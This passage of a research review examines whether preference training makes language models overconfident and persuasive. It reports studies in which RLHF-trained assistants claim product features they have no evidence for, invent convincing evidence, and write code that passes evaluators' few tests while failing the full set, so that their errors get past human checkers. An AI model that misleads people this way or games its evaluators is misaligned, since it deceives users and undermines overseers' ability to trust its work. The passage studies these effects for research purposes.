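The same idea works for DPO, where the language model itself supplies the reward. Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss and continued training a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.05 and accuracy stayed at 77%. ECE fell in 11 of 12 comparisons across six sets of questions and two ways of answering.

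As a control, they also continued training the same model with ordinary DPO on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers. ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.18 to 0.12, even without the added loss. Accuracy rose by only one point, so the model must have become less confident. Preference training therefore doesn't have to raise confidence, and its effect seems to depend on the pairs. Where the data allowed, the researchers had filtered for pairs in which one answer was clearly better.

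### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues correct reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and then computes the reward from that list. The researchers averaged the representations of many hedged answers and of the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that stands for hedging. They then remove that direction from the representation $h$ of every new answer:

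$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

In a toy example, each answer has two numbers, the first for hedging and the second for quality. A plain answer is $(0, 3)$ and its hedged version is $(2, 3)$. If the reward is the second number minus the first, the plain answer scores 3 and the hedged one scores 1. Removing the hedging direction sets the first number to zero, so both answers score 3.

In the real models, this nearly eliminated the fall in accuracy when the right answer was hedged. The fall had averaged 22.6 points, and afterwards the difference ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points across models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the models could still distinguish good answers from bad ones.

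After the correction, the models' preferences also depended more on whether they could answer the question correctly. On MMLU, the Skywork model based on Llama had preferred the direct version of a right answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it got right and 98.6% on those it got wrong. After the correction, these figures fell to 65% and 34%. The model already contained some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong, but its bias against hedges had outweighed that information.

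Results were less consistent in a test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. For each right answer, the researchers recorded which label the reward model preferred, and correlated this with whether the model had ranked the answer first. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. The Llama-based model's directions evidently carried useful information along with any bias. A half-strength correction left that model's correlation at 0.35.

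*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method that chooses which biases to correct for each new set of answers. The method learns directions in the reward model's representation for attributes such as length, confidence and flattery, checks which of them most affect the scores, and changes only the final weights that turn the representation into a reward. On a test of cases where style conflicts with what people preferred, five reward models agreed with people only 33% of the time on average, and the method raised this by 18 points. Language models trained with a corrected reward model became less wordy and less sycophantic, but the training results don't cover overconfidence.

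### What a successful repair proves

PPO-M changed the reward model and left the training prompts alone, so its lower ECE shows that the reward contributes to stated overconfidence. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of models before and after preference training, where many things change at once. But besides removing a bias, PPO-M rewards the model for stating low confidence when its answer looks bad, which would reduce overconfidence from any source, including SFT. The jump to full confidence under the original reward model is therefore better evidence that the reward model does harm than PPO-M's lower ECE is.

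Neither result shows that the raters were fooled. A reward model could favour confidence because raters missed errors in confident answers or found hedges tedious, because an AI system labelled the data, or because confident answers in the data were right more often. PPO-M and removing a direction would work in all four cases.

The evidence on hedges also covers only reward models, whereas the evidence on numerical ratings extends to the language models trained with them. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how far language models pick up these biases during RLHF. Their correction changes which answers a reward model prefers, but whether a model trained with it would hedge more, and on the right questions, remains untested.

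### When one correction makes another bias worse

Correcting a reward model can also create overconfidence. In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, with the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. In some runs, they deducted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens to discourage long answers. Answers became shorter, but the model also stated higher confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

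They call this reward bias substitution: correcting one bias redirects training towards another feature that the reward also favours. A simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the reward gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length and half a point for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Suppose also that longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and that both features follow a normal distribution. At $\beta = 1$, the average of each feature moves by its own reward plus the correlation times the other feature's reward:

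| Reward for length | Reward for confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −1.25 | +1 |

The numbers are invented, and the reward for confidence is the same in every row. In the first row, the reward for length cancels it out. Removing the reward for length leaves a bias towards confident answers, and penalising length makes that bias larger.

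The first row may also help explain why, without a length penalty, confidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment was the same after training as before, even though the same reward model's accuracy fell by 27 points in Fein and colleagues' tests when the right answer was hedged. A biased reward model evidently doesn't always make a language model more confident. Something else may have offset the bias, or earlier training may have left the assistant with few hedges to lose. The length penalty may also have discouraged hedges directly, since "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes up tokens.

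Developers could easily miss this kind of substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Training then moves the language model towards answers that are rare in that set, such as very short and very confident ones. Two corrected reward models could agree on every answer in the set and still produce different language models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testers cannot use any score computed from the fixed set alone to distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it.

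Developers can also overcorrect. They trained several newer reward models not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now penalise long answers. On grade-school maths, the AllenAI model scored the right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They recommend testing a correction on answers from at least two language models after optimisation, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. For a correction aimed at hedging, that would mean training two copies of an SFT model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected one, then checking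 whether the second copy hedges more on its wrong answers than on its right ones, and whether it has become wordier or more flattering.

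## Does the model still know when it is unsure, and is it surest where raters cannot check?

Correcting a reward model can restore hedges where they belong only if the language model still distinguishes internally between its doubtful answers and its safe ones. The strong version of learned persuasion, in which a model adjusts its tone according to which errors raters can catch, also requires this, and it requires assertiveness to rise most where raters miss errors. Neither condition has to hold if the model has merely changed its style.

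Saying that a model "knows" it is unsure means only that some measurement of the model, other than its ordinary wording, predicts its errors. The temperature correction hints that a model's answer probabilities keep some information about its errors after training. Three papers compare such a measurement with what models write, but each measures something different.

### Stated certainty and the tone of an explanation

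In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and then give an uncertainty score. They rescaled the scores using separate data and called the result internal certainty. To measure assertiveness, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on texts that human coders had rated for it. The correlation between internal certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3.

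They then ran a survey in which 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of such explanations. The automatic tone scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.55, but with internal certainty at only 0.064. (A table in the paper gives 0.593 and 0.054.)

The mismatch is smaller than the survey figure suggests, because each explanation came in three versions: the original, a less assertive rewrite and a more assertive one. Rewriting changes the tone but not the certainty score, so it automatically lowers the correlation. Among the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.14. If the rewrites moved the tone down and up by two standard deviations, that would be enough to reduce the correlation to about 0.07.

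The study's measure of "internal" certainty is also open to objection, because it is a score that GPT-4 wrote. The study therefore compares two pieces of the model's text and measures nothing inside the model. GPT-4 also gave the score after its own explanation, which may have inflated the score, because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Still, GPT-4 could evidently express some doubt in its scores that was missing from its prose.

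### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, don't ask the model for a score. They measure how much repeated answers to a trivia question differ in meaning, using the entropy

$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples with the $k$-th meaning. Ten samples that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of zero. Five for "Paris" and five for "Lyon" have an entropy of 0.69. This spread is their measure of what the model believes.

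Verbal uncertainty here means one minus the probability that a listener would give the answer after reading the reply. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore scores higher than "Bournemouth". Another language model assigns the scores.

To find where a model represents how unsure its reply will sound, Ji and colleagues took the questions it answered in the most doubtful wording and the surest wording. They averaged the model's internal representations over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging in reward models. Ji and colleagues used the representations at the last token of the question, so the model's state indicates how unsure the reply will sound before the reply begins.

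While the model wrote, they replaced its representation $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha r$, where $r$ is this direction scaled to length 1. A positive $\alpha$ made replies sound less sure, and a negative $\alpha$ surer. This worked in assistant versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and a direction found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The paper describes the match between wording and spread as only moderate. These are the results for two of the models before any steering:

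| Model | Question set | Questions the model declined | Correlation of spread with verbal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 5.4% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Open | 9.1% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 42.8% | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 1.9% | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | NQ-Open | 6.1% | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 15.4% | 0.15 |

In both models, the correlation falls as refusals rise, partly because of an artefact that Ji and colleagues point out. A model that answers "I don't know" in every sample has a spread of zero, so it counts as certain on this measure, although its wording is as doubtful as possible. These cases lower the correlation even though the model is behaving well. The question sets also differ in difficulty, so refusals may not explain the whole decline.

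Other results from the same paper are better evidence that uncertainty remains in the model. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the spread and the wording together predicted hallucinations better than the wording alone, so the samples contained information about errors that the wording left out. Ji and colleagues could also estimate Llama's spread from its representation of the question alone, and on two of the three question sets the estimates kept much of the measured spread's predictive value.

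They then steered each model so that its wording better matched the spread. Averaged over the three sets, Llama's refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% of questions, while its wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 25.7% and its right answers from 48.5% to 46.4%. About three quarters of the additional refusals therefore replaced wrong answers, although only 40% of Llama's original answers were wrong. For Mistral, 86% of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers, and 51% of its original answers were wrong. The samples held enough information to direct most of the additional refusals to questions the models would otherwise have answered wrongly.

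But the researchers created that link between uncertainty and wording themselves. A model can contain a usable signal of uncertainty that never affects its wording. Ji and colleagues also tested only finished assistants, so their results don't show whether preference training separated wording from uncertainty or the two were never closely connected.

### What an assistant told its customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RLHF. It uses an imaginary shop in which the assistant has information about three products and the customer can see only their prices. The customer asks for a feature, such as 8K resolution. The researchers control whether the assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it doesn't, or not told either way.

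Another language model then sorts the assistant's claims about that product. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before → after RLHF | Expressed uncertainty, before → after | Denied the feature, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
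| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle row matters most for overconfidence. The assistant had no information about the feature before or after training, but the rate at which it admitted this fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The researchers set the information in the prompt, so we know what the assistant could have known.

Liang and colleagues measured the model's beliefs separately from its claims, by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability of the first token of its reply. The beliefs deteriorated less than the claims. They conclude that the model hadn't become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

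Their summary measure, the Bullshit Index, is one minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim, and it rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The correlation is

$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of claims that are positive, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of belief. The index can rise simply because the model makes more positive claims. Suppose the gap in average belief stays at 1.2 standard deviations. If half the claims are positive, the correlation is 0.60 and the index is 0.40. If 90% are positive, the correlation is 0.36 and the index is 0.64, even though belief separates the two kinds of claim as well as before.

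A general tendency to make positive claims could therefore explain part of the result. If training had only made the model more inclined to say "yes", it would have multiplied the odds of a positive claim by the same factor in every row of the table. The factors are about 6 when the feature is present, 21 when the information is missing and 16 when the feature is absent. These differences suggest that training had some further effect, but the first factor is unreliable because the rate was already near 100%, where a few sorting errors would change the odds greatly.

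A sceptic can also doubt that the multiple-choice answer reflects the model's belief while it is selling a television. Training on sales conversations may have barely changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions. It would then answer them sensibly without using those answers in its sales talk.

Vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases", which the paper calls weasel words, also became 26.8% more common in the shop, so the results don't show a simple loss of hedges. The model learned to claim features it had no evidence for and to be vaguer elsewhere. A language model again judged these phrases, and people asked to identify them and other kinds of bullshit agreed with one another only slightly.

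Liang and colleagues report that false claims increased more when the truth was unknown than when it was negative. "Unknown" here means that the assistant lacked the information. The customer couldn't see the feature in either case, so the result isn't evidence that models are surest where raters can't check.

### Why a detachable tone fits both explanations

The evidence for the first condition is reasonably good. Models can retain information about their uncertainty that their replies omit, and researchers can change the tone of a reply without changing the information available to the model.

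However, this doesn't favour persuasion over style. Suppose preference training moves a model along the direction that Ji and colleagues found. Under the style explanation, the shift is the same size on every question, whereas under the persuasion explanation it is larger on questions where raters miss errors. Either way, the underlying uncertainty can survive, and adding the direction back would restore hedges.

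If the first condition failed, we could rule out strong persuasion, but showing that it holds isn't enough to establish strong persuasion. For that, we also need evidence about where the extra assertiveness appears.

### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to notice. One task used QuALITY questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

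The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO, once with each of two reward models. One had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. One minus this rate is the error-catching rate $c$. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

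| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | $c$ before | $c$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

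In the approval model, $c$ was a fixed property of raters and tasks, apart from the effect of tone. These results suggest that training can lower $c$ in other ways. A lower $c$ makes asserting a doubtful answer more rewarding than it was at the start of training.

Wen and colleagues worked out how the models misled people by reading the answers and the evaluators' comments, but they didn't measure assertive wording. They cite Hosking and colleagues for the claim that people approve assertive errors. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, picked quotations that suited its answer and contradicted itself less. In one example, about open-access journals, the replies from before and after training both open with the same hedge, "I think Answer B is right", but the later reply adds statistics, which convinced the evaluator.

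The results for programs show the same thing more clearly, because code has no confident tone. The trained model's programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote, even when they failed the full set. So a model can learn to get errors past people without sounding surer. The study provides good evidence about $c$ but almost none about hedging.

Another test bears on whether the model knew its programs were wrong. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. The probe had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than guessing in their model. A different probe might succeed, but this result does not support the idea that the model recognised its errors and hid them.

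### A disputed training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the question-answering runs could not reward truth. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and it showed the reward model no passage at all. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were intentional, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

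Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training result for the general reward model, though without human evaluators. Their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time and then argued for it. When the researchers gave the model and the reward model the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and revised the prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They also removed the passages again while keeping the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the original result. They didn't retest the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming model, so the dispute weakens those results without overturning them.

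Even if we accept the reply, the question-answering runs show what happens when the reward barely penalizes errors, which is not usual in preference training. They also fit the weak version of learned persuasion better than the strong one. If a model always picks B and has seen too little of the passage to know the answer, it has no knowledge to hide and has learned a way of arguing that works on every question.

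### Feedback before and after the outcome

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed rewards. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. The comparison varies how well the reward detects errors while keeping the tasks the same, which is much of what is required to test persuasion.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the trained models in *Machine Bullshit*, reports another comparison, between copies of the same model trained on two kinds of feedback about conversations in a shop. Under immediate feedback, a simulated customer rated the assistant at the end of the conversation. Under hindsight feedback, the customer first chose a product and learned whether it had the requested feature, then rated the assistant. Hindsight raises $c$ in the approval model because the customer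 discovers a false claim before giving the rating.

Buying a product without the feature the customer wanted scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. The cheapest product with the feature scored 1, and more expensive ones with it scored less. When the model was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, both rose. In one example, where no product on offer had 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the model trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

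This is good evidence that false assurances depend on whether raters discover errors before they give their ratings. A general preference for directness wouldn't produce the difference, since "None of these has 8K" is as direct as a false yes. But a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers who gave the training feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly human raters would create the same incentive. Neither of the two main measures, purchase scores and satisfaction, shows how often an assistant hedges when it is unsure.

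### An experiment to separate persuasion from style

In a decisive test, two groups of raters would choose between the same answers, one group with reliable sources and plenty of time and the other with neither. Researchers would train two copies of one SFT model, each on one group's choices, and then count the hedges in each copy's replies to new questions with known answers.

Comparing the two copies' overall hedging rates would be misleading. Raters who can check answers also give better feedback about truth, so the copy trained on their feedback may become more accurate and have less reason to hedge. The comparison should therefore cover answers with equal internal confidence, but sharpening complicates this by raising confidence without raising accuracy. One solution is to group the questions by the SFT model's confidence before preference training, measured by how often repeated samples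 agree, and to confirm that both trained copies are about equally accurate within each group.

The two explanations should then diverge, because in the approval model the same doubtful answer can earn more if hedged for careful raters and more if asserted to careless ones. If raters simply find hedges tedious, their ability to check makes no difference. With invented numbers, the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge, among questions on which the SFT model was about 60% confident, might look like this:

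| Cause of the lost hedges | SFT model | Trained by raters who can check | Trained by raters who can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Persuasion only | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| Both | 50% | 20% | 5% |

An even drop in hedging, as in the top row, would indicate style, while a larger drop on the errors raters couldn't check would indicate persuasion. With 1,000 answers in each group and hedging rates near 20%, a difference of five points would be almost three standard errors. The researchers would still need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently.

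Right answers can serve as a control for wrong answers given at the same confidence. If the confidence measure captures all the model's information about its accuracy, both should lose hedges equally. If wrong answers lose more, the model has information about its errors that the measure missed.

The two groups of raters might also differ in how much they dislike hedges. Raters who have the correct answer may find it especially pointless for a response to say "I think" before giving that answer. To measure this, the researchers could show both groups pairs of correct answers that are identical except that one includes a hedge.

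A larger drop in the last column would support learned persuasion but not its strong version, because selection could give each copy its own fixed habit. To test that version, the researchers would train a single model with both groups, tell it in each prompt who will judge the answer, and see whether its hedging changes with the judge.

None of these studies both varied how well the feedback detected errors and counted hedges at equal confidence, and perhaps nobody has. Wen and colleagues and *RLHS* varied only the feedback. Ji and colleagues measured wording against uncertainty but did not vary the training.

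The imaginary shop could provide an easier first test. Its customers can see prices but not features, so they would catch a false claim about a price but miss one about a feature. Researchers could withhold both from the assistant and train it on immediate feedback. If training changes the assistant's style, it should admit ignorance less often about both, whereas if it learns to persuade, it should bluff mainly about features.
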